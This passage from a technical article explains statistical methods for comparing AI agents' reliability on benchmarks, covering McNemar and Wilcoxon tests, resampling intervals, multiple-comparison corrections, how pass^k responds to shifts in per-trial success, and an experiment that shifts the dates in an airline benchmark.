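At least six tasks must change, all in the same direction, for the exact p-value to fall below 0.05. GPT-6.1 Sol's four-task lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench is too small. Even if Sol always passed every task that Fable always passed, the p-value would be 0.125.

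The test misses any improvement that falls short of a perfect record, so a task that goes from no passes in three trials to two counts as unchanged. Chance also produces many gains and losses. On a task with a true success rate of 0.8, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of two identical agents passes all three trials. Twenty such tasks would produce about ten changes on average, which makes a true effect harder to detect.

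Applying the test to all 150 pairs of single trials would not solve this problem, because the third trial of one version does not correspond to any particular trial of the other, and trials of the same task are not independent evidence about the versions.

### Wilcoxon's test: changes in the number of passes

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, from 1945, uses the number of passes on each task. The tester subtracts the old count from the new one, drops the tasks with no change, and ranks the rest by the size of the change, ignoring its direction. The tester then adds up the ranks of the tasks that improved and compares the sum with the totals that would be likely if the directions were random. With three trials per task, each remaining change is one, two or three passes, so many tasks tie and the software has to allow for ties.

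This test detects partial improvements, such as a rise from one pass to two. But it treats a rise from zero passes to one the same as a rise from two to three, and with three trials, only the second increases pass^3.

The two tests can give significant results in opposite directions. Suppose 12 tasks go from no passes to two, six go from three passes to two, and the rest don't change. The total number of passes rises by 18, and Wilcoxon's test favours the new version with a p-value of about 0.003. But the new version has lost six always-passed tasks and gained none, so McNemar's test favours the old one with a p-value of 0.031. Both results are correct, because the new version passes more trials overall but passes every trial on fewer tasks.

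When every task improves in the same way, Wilcoxon's test is usually more sensitive than McNemar's. Suppose a new version raises the success rate from 0.8 to 0.9 on each of 50 tasks. With three trials per task, McNemar's test has about a 60% chance of detecting the change and Wilcoxon's about 65%, using a normal approximation. With five trials per task, the chances are just over 70% and just over 80%. So a nonsignificant result at these sample sizes is weak evidence that nothing changed.

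### Resampling whole tasks

Neither test measures the size of the gain in pass^k. To estimate it, the tester calculates the difference between the two versions' scores on each task, resamples the tasks many times, as Li and colleagues did for single scores on Thinkingbox, and averages the differences in each sample. The middle 95% of these averages forms an interval. For the 22-point gain, the interval runs from about 12 to 34 points if the new version gained 11 tasks and lost none, and from about 6 to 38 if it gained 16 and lost five.

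Each draw has to keep both versions' results on a task together, because drawing separately for each version would lose the advantage of testing both on the same tasks.

Resampling works with any score. With five trials per task, for example, the tester can compare unbiased estimates of pass^3, which give a task with four passes a score of 0.4 instead of zero. This comparison uses more of the data than McNemar's test and measures reliability more directly than Wilcoxon's.

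The resampled interval can be too narrow when few tasks change. If the new version gains four of the 50 tasks and loses none, the interval excludes zero, although the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125. If no task changes, the interval has zero width. For a small benchmark, a sensible report would give the resampled interval for the gain in pass^k, the numbers of tasks gained and lost, and the exact McNemar p-value.

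### What makes computer-use agents unreliable

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's and Wilcoxon's tests to agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers office software, web browsing and system settings. Each agent attempted 361 tasks three times in each setting. The study separates three possible causes of unreliability: randomness while the agent runs, ambiguous instructions, and plans that vary between attempts.

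To test the effect of randomness, the researchers set three smaller models to temperature 0 and fixed the calculations so that server load couldn't affect them. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three changes were significant. Each model still passed fewer tasks in all three trials than in an average single trial, so some variation remained. Giving Qwen one written plan to reuse in every trial brought its score back to 21.9%.

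The other experiments mostly used three stronger models, which newer ones have since replaced. The table gives the change in pass^3 in percentage points, and a dagger marks a significant McNemar result (p < 0.05).

| Change to the test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | −3.8 | −5.5† | −0.2 |
| Clearer instructions | +12.2† | +6.1† | +2.5 |
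| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | +10.3† | +5.6† | +13.9† |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | +17.8† | +9.4† | +27.7† |
| Plan based on earlier trials | +4.2 | −4.1† | +5.3† |
| The same plan after another revision | +7.5† | −1.1 | +4.2 |

The baseline for the two rows on plans is the test with clearer instructions. The row on cosmetic changes combines one trial on the original desktop with one on each of two altered desktops. The changes were to the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone.

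Clearer instructions helped all three models, but part of the gain came from fixing errors in the benchmark. GPT-5 rewrote each instruction after reading the code that grades the task. One original instruction called for five addresses, but the grader accepted exactly three, so agents that followed the instruction failed. The rewritten version called for three, and all three trials passed. The researchers also corrected 25 rewrites by hand, 20 because they had made the task impossible and five because they had made it trivial. The gain therefore reflects careful rewriting with access to the grader.

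Some ambiguous instructions would also confuse a human assistant. When a user asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 changed it for the open document, but the grader required a change to the program's settings for all new documents. The agent corrected the setting after feedback from a simulated user.

In the rows on retries, each trial could include up to six attempts and the agent always learned whether it had failed, so these rows don't measure one-attempt reliability. The value of the feedback is the gap between the two kinds of retry, which was 7.5 points for GPT-5, 3.8 for Claude and 13.8 for Kimi. The study tested each kind only against the original setting, so it gives no p-value for this gap. The feedback also came from a simulator that had access to inside information about the task, and it sometimes included the exact setting and value that the grader required.

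Plans drawn from earlier trials helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude less reliable, and revising Claude's plan restored its reliability to nearly the original level. The plans relied on correct verdicts about earlier trials of the same tasks, so an agent working on new requests could not get the same help. Of the changes tested, clearer instructions have the strongest case for practical use because they don't require retries or earlier attempts.

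The results also show that the two tests can give different answers, so they need to be reported separately. With clearer instructions, Claude gained a net 22 always-passed tasks, which was significant under McNemar's test, but the change in its number of passes was not significant under Wilcoxon's. Kimi's net gain of nine always-passed tasks was not significant, but its number of passes rose significantly.

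The study reports the net change in always-passed tasks but not the separate gains and losses. With plans from earlier trials, GPT-5 gained a net 15 tasks and Claude lost a net 15, but only Claude's result was significant. The study's formula implies that at least 59 tasks changed status for GPT-5 and at most 57 for Claude. With both counts, readers could have seen this directly and calculated the exact p-values.

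### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues used the variation in their SWE-Bench-Verified results to calculate how many runs are needed to detect a given gain in pass@1. A run is one trial of all 500 tasks. The table gives the runs needed per agent at the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed between runs.

| True gain in pass@1 | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
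|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures come from the formula

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gain. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gain of size Δ, at 80%. At the median noise level, raising the power to 95% increases the number of runs for a two-point gain from 9 to 15. Halving the gain makes the number about four times as large. Detecting one point at the median noise level takes 36 runs per agent, or 36,000 trials for the two agents together.

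The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that both agents have the same known standard deviation. Eleven of the 12 configurations passed a check for normality, though ten runs are too few for a strict check. The assumption of a known standard deviation matters more, because a tester with two runs per agent has to estimate it from those runs, which raises the cutoff for significance from 1.96 to 4.3 standard errors. The smallest numbers in the table are too low unless earlier runs have established the standard deviation.

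The standard deviation also depends on benchmark size. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, it would be about three times as large, and detecting a two-point gain at median noise would take about 90 runs instead of nine. The total number of trials would stay about the same. Because σ measures only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, a significant result would establish a gain on those tasks but not necessarily on others.

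These numbers do not apply to pass^k. An unbiased estimate of pass^8 takes at least eight runs, and it is much noisier than an estimate of pass@1. If two agents pass each of 500 tasks about 90% of the time, detecting a two-point gap between them takes about eight runs per agent for pass@1 and more than 100 for pass^8.

Pass^8 can still be useful for comparisons, because a small change in the per-trial success rate can produce a much larger change in pass^8. To estimate a test's power, the tester has to decide how large a gain in pass^k would matter, then repeatedly simulate the planned test with the same number of tasks and trials, using success rates from a pilot study. The power is the share of simulated tests that detect the gain.

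### Correcting for many comparisons

A p-value threshold of 0.05 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. Comparing every pair of 26 agents takes 325 tests, which would produce about 16 false alarms on average if all the agents were equally good. Testing pass^1, pass^2 and pass^3 separately, or trying both McNemar's and Wilcoxon's tests, creates more chances for a false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 325 tests, the threshold is 0.00015. An exact McNemar test could reach it only if at least 14 tasks changed in the same direction, so tests on small benchmarks would rarely detect a difference.

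The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. All results up to the last one that meets its limit count as significant. For five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.027, 0.035 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results count, while under Bonferroni only the first would.

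Benjamini–Hochberg suits a leaderboard or a search for promising changes, where a few false positives do little harm. Bonferroni is better when acting on even one false positive would do serious harm. A single comparison that the tester chose in advance needs no correction.

The computer-use study made 24 comparisons with two tests each and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the changes had an effect, about two of the 48 tests would be significant by chance. The study reports 32 significant results, so most of them are probably real. With those results, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff could be no higher than 0.033, and some of the weaker findings might not meet it.

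Milletarì and Kundu's comparison has the same problem at the level of single tasks. They found that 164 of 507 tasks changed by more than their individual 95% intervals allowed for. About 25 would do so by chance if training had changed nothing, so a developer shouldn't treat every listed regression as real before running more trials.

### Why rankings by pass^k can be unstable

CAR-bench, an agent benchmark with a public contest, ranks teams by the share of tasks they pass in all three trials, so a team gets no credit for a task if its agent fails one trial by chance. Ranking by pass@1 counts each of the three results separately.

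The difference grows with k. Suppose one agent passes each of 50 tasks with probability 0.80 and another with probability 0.85. With eight trials per task, pass@1 ranks the weaker agent first about 3% of the time, while pass^8 computed from the same trials does so about 10% of the time. Such reversals become common among many closely matched agents.

More trials reduce this noise, but the order of the agents can still depend on k, as it does on Thinkingbox. A ranking by pass^k should therefore include the value of k and a range of ranks for each agent. The resampled tasks that give intervals for a gain can also give this range. Milletarì and Kundu cite an anonymous manuscript submitted to ICLR 2027, *Are agent reliability rankings real? A statistical treatment of the pass^k metric*, as another analysis of uncertainty in these scores.

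Even pass@1 doesn't clearly rank agents with similar scores. A LessWrong post, *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, compared all 325 pairs of 26 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by resampling tasks and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It found no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs next to each other in the ranking, and in 23% of all pairs. This doesn't establish that the agents in those pairs are equally good, although the post calls them "statistically equivalent". Establishing that would require an interval for their difference narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters.

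*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22 agent benchmarks using a reliability coefficient that is 1 when the measured scores perfectly reflect the true differences between agents and 0 when they are all noise. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it looks like the opposite, because the coefficient depends on how widely the agents' abilities are spread. A benchmark that easily separates the strongest agents from the weakest can have a high coefficient even if it cannot tell which of two closely ranked agents is better.

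The coefficient was much lower, between 0.15 and 0.84, for ranking models regardless of scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 15 points across four scaffolds, while the agents ranked fifth to thirteenth were within about five points of one another. Someone choosing a finished product can compare whole systems, but showing that one model is better than another requires results from several scaffolds.

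Adding similar tasks does little to solve this problem. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10, because the data include too few scaffolds. For ranking models across different kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are for single-trial success. Ranking by pass^k would also require enough repeated trials of each task in every scaffold.

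## How a change in per-trial success moves the all-trials score

Suppose a new prompt layout lowers an agent's chance of booking a flight correctly from 95% to 90%. The chance of eight correct bookings in a row then falls from 66% to 43%. A small change in pass@1 can therefore cause a large change in pass^k, though pass^k can also stay almost the same when pass@1 changes a lot. How much pass^k moves depends on how reliable the agent was before the change and on which tasks the change affects.

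### The effect of a small shift

The probability p^k is a product of k equal factors. If p changes by a small amount d, each factor contributes a change of d times the other k − 1 factors, so p^k changes by about

k × p^(k−1) × d

Dividing the change in pass^k by p^k gives a relative change of about k × d/p. So if an agent's per-trial success rate falls by 1% of its value, its pass^k falls by about k%.

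The formula is accurate only for small shifts. When p falls from 0.95 to 0.90 with k = 8, it gives a loss of 28 points, but the true loss is 23, because the curve p^k becomes less steep as p falls. For a larger shift, it is better to divide the new rate by the old one and raise the result to the power k. Here (0.90/0.95)^8 is 0.65, so the agent keeps 65% of its earlier pass^8.

The table shows how many points of pass^k an agent loses for each point it loses in per-trial success, when the shift is small.

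| Per-trial success rate | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.00004 |
| 0.70 | 1.47 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 1.92 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 2.43 | 3.83 | 2.70 |
| 0.95 | 2.71 | 5.59 | 7.55 |
| 0.99 | 2.94 | 7.46 | 16.5 |

Pass^k magnifies a small change in the per-trial success rate p only where k × p^(k−1) is above 1. The break-even rate is p = k^(−1/(k−1)), which is about 0.58 for k = 3, 0.67 for k = 5, 0.74 for k = 8 and 0.85 for k = 20. Below that rate, pass^k still shrinks by a larger percentage than p does, but it is already so low that it falls by fewer points. If a new layout lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to 40% on every task, pass@1 falls by ten points and pass^8 by only 0.3. A tester who looks only at pass^8 could conclude that the layout did no harm.

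Unlike pass^k, which falls most when an agent gets worse at its easiest tasks, pass@k falls most when it gets worse at its hardest. *RSPO* (2025), which describes a method of training models to maximise pass@k, derives a weight of k × (1−p)^(k−1) for each task. The weight is largest for tasks the model almost never passes. With k = 8 and a success rate of 0.1, losing one point of per-trial success lowers pass@8 by 3.8 points and barely changes pass^8.

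Because the scores weight tasks differently, they can move in opposite directions. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this to explain how training for pass@k can lower pass@1. Pass^k can likewise fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose a new layout lowers the success rate on one task from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises it on another from 0.3 to 0.6. Averaged over the two tasks, pass@1 rises from 65% to 70%, while pass^8 falls from 50% to 9%.

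### A loss on every task or on a few

If three of a benchmark's 50 tasks go from always passed to never passed, pass@1 falls by six points. Pass^8 also falls by six, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to the eighth power. If the success rate on every task instead falls from 0.95 to 0.89, pass@1 again falls by six points, but pass^8 falls by 27. The table shows three more ways to lose six points of pass@1.

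| Change in per-trial success | Loss in pass@1 | Loss in pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, from 1 to 0.94 | 6 points | 39 points |
| All 50 tasks, from 0.95 to 0.89 | 6 | 27 |
| Three tasks, from 1 to 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All 50 tasks, from 0.74 to 0.68 | 6 | 4 |
| Six tasks, from 0.5 to 0 | 6 | 0.05 |

If no task improves, the all-trials score can fall by at most 39 points. A given drop in a task's per-trial success rate lowers its all-trials score most when the rate starts at 1, and the first points lost from 1 lower it more than later ones. The worst case is therefore a small, equal drop on tasks that the agent always passed.

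The results for individual tasks show whether a few tasks broke or every task became less reliable. With eight trials per task, three broken tasks go from eight passes to none. If per-trial success instead falls from 0.95 to 0.89 on every task, the expected number of tasks that pass every trial drops from about 33 to about 20, and most of the tasks with mixed results fail only one or two trials. This matters for repairs because a developer can look for a specific cause in the transcripts of three broken tasks, whereas no single task stands out after a uniform loss.

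Raising the success rate to the eighth power magnifies the noise from repeated trials along with the shift, so the larger fall in pass^8 is not stronger evidence of a change. For the uniform loss, with eight trials per task before and after, the six-point fall in pass@1 is 3.1 times its standard error, while the 27-point fall in pass^8 is only 2.8 times its standard error.

A test on the whole benchmark can miss a loss confined to a few tasks. If three tasks stop passing every trial and none start, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. But if nothing had changed on a task, the chance that all eight passes would fall in one setting and all eight failures in the other is about 0.00016. That result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tasks, so a tester who suspects such a loss should also test each task separately.

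### Three scores when the condition varies

So far, each setting had one success rate per task. In use, an agent may meet several conditions, and pass^k then depends on how the k trials are divided among them. Suppose the agent always books Mia Li's flight correctly with one prompt layout and succeeds 60% of the time with another. If both layouts are equally common, pass@1 is 80%, but the agent has three different all-trials scores for k = 4.

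| Score | How the trials use the layouts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-condition | All four use one layout, and the tester averages over layouts | (1.0^4 + 0.6^4) / 2 | 0.565 |
| Random-condition | Each trial draws its layout at random | 0.8^4 | 0.410 |
| Balanced | Two trials use each layout | 1.0^2 × 0.6^2 | 0.360 |

Same-condition pass^k applies when each user picks one condition and keeps it. A company, for example, usually writes its prompt once and runs the agent with it for months. If half of companies use each layout, the average chance of four correct bookings is 0.565, but each company's own chance is either 1 or 0.13, depending on its layout. A company that knows its layout should use the score for that layout instead of the average.

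Random-condition pass^k applies when the condition changes unpredictably from one request to the next, for example when customers' own software formats each message. Every trial then has the same 80% chance of success before its layout is known, and the trials are independent.

Balanced pass^k is right for a schedule that includes every condition equally often, such as a report an agent prepares once for each month of the year. The calculation also works when the conditions occur in fixed but unequal shares. If a nightly job succeeds with probability a on weekdays and b on weekends, its chance of a week without failure is a^5 × b^2.

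The same-condition score's lead over the other two widens as k grows.

| k | Same-condition | Random-condition | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.410 | 0.360 |
| 8 | 0.508 | 0.168 | 0.130 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The same-condition score levels off at one half here, the share of conditions in which the agent never fails. The other two scores go to zero because some trials keep using the bad layout.

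### Why the order never changes

The same-condition score is never below the random-condition score, which is never below the balanced score. To prove this, let m be the average success rate over the conditions. The curve p^k bends upwards, so it never goes below the straight line that touches it at m:

p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

Averaging both sides over the conditions removes the last term, because the differences p − m average to zero. The average of p^k, which is the same-condition score, is therefore at least m^k, the random-condition score.

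The other half of the proof uses the logarithm, which bends downwards and so never rises above its own touching line:

ln p ≤ ln m + (p − m)/m

Averaging again removes the last term, so the average of ln p is at most ln m. Multiplying by k and undoing the logarithm turns the left side into the balanced score and the right side into m^k. If the agent never succeeds in one condition, ln p is undefined there, but the balanced score is zero, so the inequality still holds. All three scores are equal only when every condition has the same success rate.

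The example shows why the random-condition score lies in the middle. Four random draws give the same layout every time with probability 1/8, and the average chance of four passes is then 0.565. A three-to-one split has probability 1/2 and an average chance of 0.408, and an even split has probability 3/8 and an average chance of 0.360. Weighting these chances by their probabilities gives a score of 0.410.

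Let m and V be the mean and variance of the success rate across conditions, and let k be the number of trials. When the conditions differ only slightly, the same-condition score is higher than m^k by a fraction of about k(k−1)/2 × V/m², and the balanced score is lower than m^k by a fraction of about k/2 × V/m². The first difference is about k − 1 times as large as the second. If the two layouts had success rates of 0.95 and 0.85, the score for k = 8 would be 0.468 with the same layout in every trial, 0.430 with a random layout in each trial, and 0.425 with balanced layouts. In this example, keeping the layout fixed affects the score much more than whether changing layouts are random or balanced.

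A benchmark's pass^k averages these scores over tasks, so the order is the same. But comparing the totals under each condition can miss the problem. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 1.0 under the first layout and 0.6 under the second, and the other half have the reverse. Pass@1 is 80% and pass^4 is 56.5% with either layout, so the layout appears to make no difference. Yet for a user whose layout changes at random between trials, pass^4 would be only 41%. The tester has to compare the layouts task by task to find this problem.

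### The same mathematics in older software

Engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. To protect critical systems against programming errors, they had several teams write the same program separately and ran the versions side by side. They hoped the versions would fail independently, so that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together only once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the chance of two separately written versions failing together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs. The versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make a version fail.

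In an invented example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a software version fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.00336% of inputs. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, because a few inputs are difficult for every development team.

A redundant system fails when all its versions fail, so shared difficulty makes it more likely to fail. Replacing failures with passes in the probability that two versions both fail gives the same-condition score for k = 2. With pass^k, the shared condition makes it more likely that all trials pass.

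Outcomes can also coincide less often than they would if they were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers teams that must use different development methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a system of five versions built with three equally good methods should spread the methods as evenly as possible, using them two, two and one times instead of three, one and one. An even spread makes it least likely that all versions fail, just as it makes the balanced score the lowest of the three.

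*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems that write, defend and test software. It measures dependence with a ratio that is 1 when failures are independent, above 1 when they coincide more often than independent failures would, and below 1 when they coincide less often. If two attempts at Mia Li's booking were independent, the chance that both fail would be 4%. When both attempts share a randomly chosen layout, the chance is 8%, so the ratio is 2. When each layout gets one attempt, the ratio is 0, because attempts on one of the layouts never fail.

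### A warning sign that gives false alarms

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) extends the same-condition inequality to hidden conditions. It describes an agent's run as a series of random steps that ends in success with probability R. If k runs are independent and each succeeds with probability R, pass^k is R^k. But the runs may share a hidden state, such as a prompt template or the contents of a cache. If the runs are independent once that state is known, and R is the average success rate over the possible states, then pass^k is at least R^k and pass@k is at most 1 − (1−R)^k. The proof is the one above, with the hidden state in place of the layout.

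*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a diagnostic based on this theorem. The tester estimates pass^k, subtracts the average success rate raised to the power k, and treats a large positive gap as a sign of hidden correlation between trials. The theorem is correct, but the gap is a poor indicator of such correlation.

On a single task with one batch of trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is never above the observed pass rate raised to the power k, so the gap between them can't be positive, whatever the true correlation between trials. With four passes in five trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^3 is 0.40 and the cube of the pass rate is 0.512, so the gap is −0.112. A count of passes doesn't show which trials shared a state, so we can't use it to measure the effect of sharing one.

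Over a whole benchmark, the gap is usually positive, but differences in the agent's success rate between tasks are enough to produce it, even if trials are independent. Claude Opus 5's results on Thinkingbox, for example, give a gap of more than 47 points at k = 20, which large enough differences between tasks could produce on their own.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes task difficulty among its examples of a shared state, so its theorem covers this case. Two trials of a randomly drawn task are correlated because both are likely to pass if the task is easy. Milletarì and Kundu explain that in their model, the same trials are independent once the task is known. A tester who wants to know whether a cache or a server fault linked the trials needs to rule out differences between tasks, which the proposed gap doesn't do. The check in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* used simulated data, so it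 doesn't show how the gap behaves on real benchmarks.

The gap between the all-trials score and aᵏ, where a is the average per-trial success rate and k is the number of trials, can be larger for a more consistent agent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in trial results that comes from differences between tasks. They compare two agents that both succeed 73% of the time, with intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. For pass-or-fail results and k = 2, the gap equals the intraclass correlation multiplied by a(1−a), which is 13 points for the more consistent agent and 6 points for the other.

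Their results on the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, follow the same pattern. GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of single trials correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.304. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, with a correlation of 0.629. The gap for k = 2 is therefore about 2 points for GPT-4o and about 16 for GPT-5, so a tester who took a large gap as a sign of trouble would investigate the better model.

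A better check compares pairs of trials within each task. The tester runs several trials in each of several sessions, then calculates how often both trials pass in pairs from the same session and in pairs from different sessions. If the session makes no difference, the two rates are equal on average. Differences in difficulty between tasks cannot create a gap, because both trials in every pair come from the same task.

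Suppose an agent passes a task in all ten trials of one session and in six of ten trials of another. Both trials pass in 60 of the 90 pairs drawn from the same session (67%), and in 60 of the 100 pairs with one trial from each session (60%). The tester can check whether chance could explain this seven-point gap by shuffling the 20 results between the sessions many times. About 9% of shuffles give a gap at least this large, so one such task is weak evidence that the sessions differ, but the same pattern over many tasks would be convincing.

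### The time of day as a shared condition

Trials run close together share whatever state the model's servers are in. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests models on the same tasks every day, reports that every model's accuracy varied slightly from day to day over two weeks in August 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro varied most, and no model's accuracy rose or fell steadily. Some of this variation is repeat noise, which would appear even if the day had no effect.

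In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested whether a model's performance varies regularly over time. They gave a fixed 2024 version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Because they used only one problem, differences in difficulty could not affect the result. They found six significant rhythms, with periods from about nine hours to about a week, and interpreted them as a daily cycle whose shape changes over the week. Changing server load is a possible cause, but they did not measure it.

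The rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the averages of ten answers, but they explain only about 1% of the variance between single answers. The share is higher for averages because averaging removes much of the random variation. The 1% figure follows from the published strengths of the six rhythms, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.026, compared with 0.260 for individual scores.

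An effect of this size would barely change pass^k. If an agent's success rate averaged 0.90 and varied over time with a standard deviation of 0.026, running all eight trials at the same moment would raise the expected pass^8 from 43.0% to about 44.1%.

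## Changing only the dates in an airline benchmark

The airline tasks in τ²-Bench take place in May 2024. A developer who publishes code as sshh12 tested whether the year matters by comparing the original tasks with 14 versions whose dates were shifted to years from 1924 to 2124. The experiment is in a repository called tau2-bench-time-ablations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, attempted all 50 tasks five times in each of the 15 versions, or 3,750 trials in total.

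The original dates gave the lowest success rate of the 15 versions, and 2029 gave the highest.

| | Original dates (2024) | Dates moved to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials passed | 145 of 250 (58.0%) | 174 of 250 (69.6%) |
| Tasks passed in all five trials | 17 of 50 (34%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Trials passed on the remaining tasks | 60 of 165 (36%) | 34 of 110 (31%) |

Pass@1 rose by 11.6 points and pass^5 by 22. The extra passes came from tasks the agent now passed in every trial, and it did no better on the tasks it still sometimes failed.

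Changing the year shouldn't affect the right answer to these tasks. In task 43, as SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* describes it, a customer asks to cancel a basic-economy booking after the agent has seen their unrelated business-class booking, and the agent has to apply the basic-economy rules. In task 48, a customer claims to have booked this morning and so to qualify for the airline's 24-hour cancellation window, but the booking is 13 days old according to the record. The agent has to compare two dates in that task, but they stay 13 days apart if the shift moves both equally.

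### How strong the evidence is

The Wilson interval for pass^5 is about 22% to 48% with the original dates (17 of 50 tasks) and 42% to 69% with the 2029 dates. McNemar's test is a better guide than the overlap between these intervals, but its p-value depends on how many tasks lost their perfect record with the 2029 dates. The p-value is 0.001 if no tasks did, 0.0034 with one loss and 12 gains, and 0.007 with two losses and 13 gains. The experiment made 14 comparisons with the original dates, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The rise in pass^5 meets this threshold only if at most one task lost its perfect record.

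For single trials, a standard comparison of 145 passes in 250 with 174 in 250 gives a p-value of 0.007. This is the smallest of the 14 p-values, but it is also above the threshold.

That comparison pools the 250 trials as if they were unrelated, which makes the evidence about these 50 tasks look weaker than it is. The totals in the table limit how large the repeat noise can be. The 17 tasks with a perfect record under the original dates and the 28 under the 2029 dates add nothing to the noise estimate, which is largest when the remaining passes are spread as evenly as possible over the remaining tasks. Even then, the gain has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.3 in the standard comparison, and the p-value falls to about 0.0008. That meets the Bonferroni threshold, so repeat noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap on these tasks.

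The strength of the evidence for a claim about other airline requests depends on how much the gain varied from task to task. If the gains had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across the 50 tasks, the p-value would again be about 0.007. If they varied more, the evidence would be weaker.

All 14 shifted versions beat the original, but the other 13 comparisons add less evidence than they seem to because every comparison uses the same 250 trials with the original dates. One unlucky set of those trials would make all 14 shifted versions look better. If dates made no difference, each of the 15 versions would be equally likely to come last, so the original would have a 1 in 15 chance of doing so. That chance would be 1 in 16,384 if the comparisons were independent, like 14 coin tosses.

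Comparing the original with the average of the 14 other versions would be more useful, because the original is the only version not chosen for its result. If the others averaged 64%, for example, the six-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.03, using the highest estimate of repeat noise.

It also matters whether the 14 shifted versions differ from one another. Under the same ceiling on repeat noise, each version's pass rate has a standard error of at most about 2.4 points. At that maximum, the best and worst of 14 equally good versions would be about eight points apart on average, and more than 11.5 points apart only 5% of the time. All 14 scores lie between 58.0% and 69.6%, a span of 11.6 points. Comparing the best and worst versions could therefore show a difference only if the lowest shifted version scored almost as low as the original, or if the true noise is well below the ceiling.

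A more sensitive test would use all the results. It would shuffle each task's 70 trials among the 14 shifted dates many times and check whether the dates' real averages vary more than the shuffled averages.

These calculations can't rule out a difference between the runs that has nothing to do with dates. If each version's trials ran as a batch, a slow server or a series of timeouts would look like an effect of the year. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*, a page that collects published scores, lists 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost exactly its score here with 2029 dates. That figure is for the benchmark's earlier version and probably comes from a different setup, so the match may be a coincidence. But it may also mean that something lowered the score in this experiment's original run.

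### Larger tests of the date in the prompt

Two studies from late 2026 changed only the date in a model's system prompt, the text that comes before a user's message. They tested single answers to questions rather than agents, but covered far more models and dates.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, ran nine models with a prompt line giving the current date, which they set to each day of 2024. A language model checked that no question depended on the date. The table shows the gap between each model's scores on its best and worst dates.

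| Test | Average gap over nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.8 | 7.3 |

A typical date affects accuracy much less than the best and worst days of the year do. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, MMLU accuracy differed by 2.1 points between the best and worst dates, but the standard deviation across dates was about 0.5 points.

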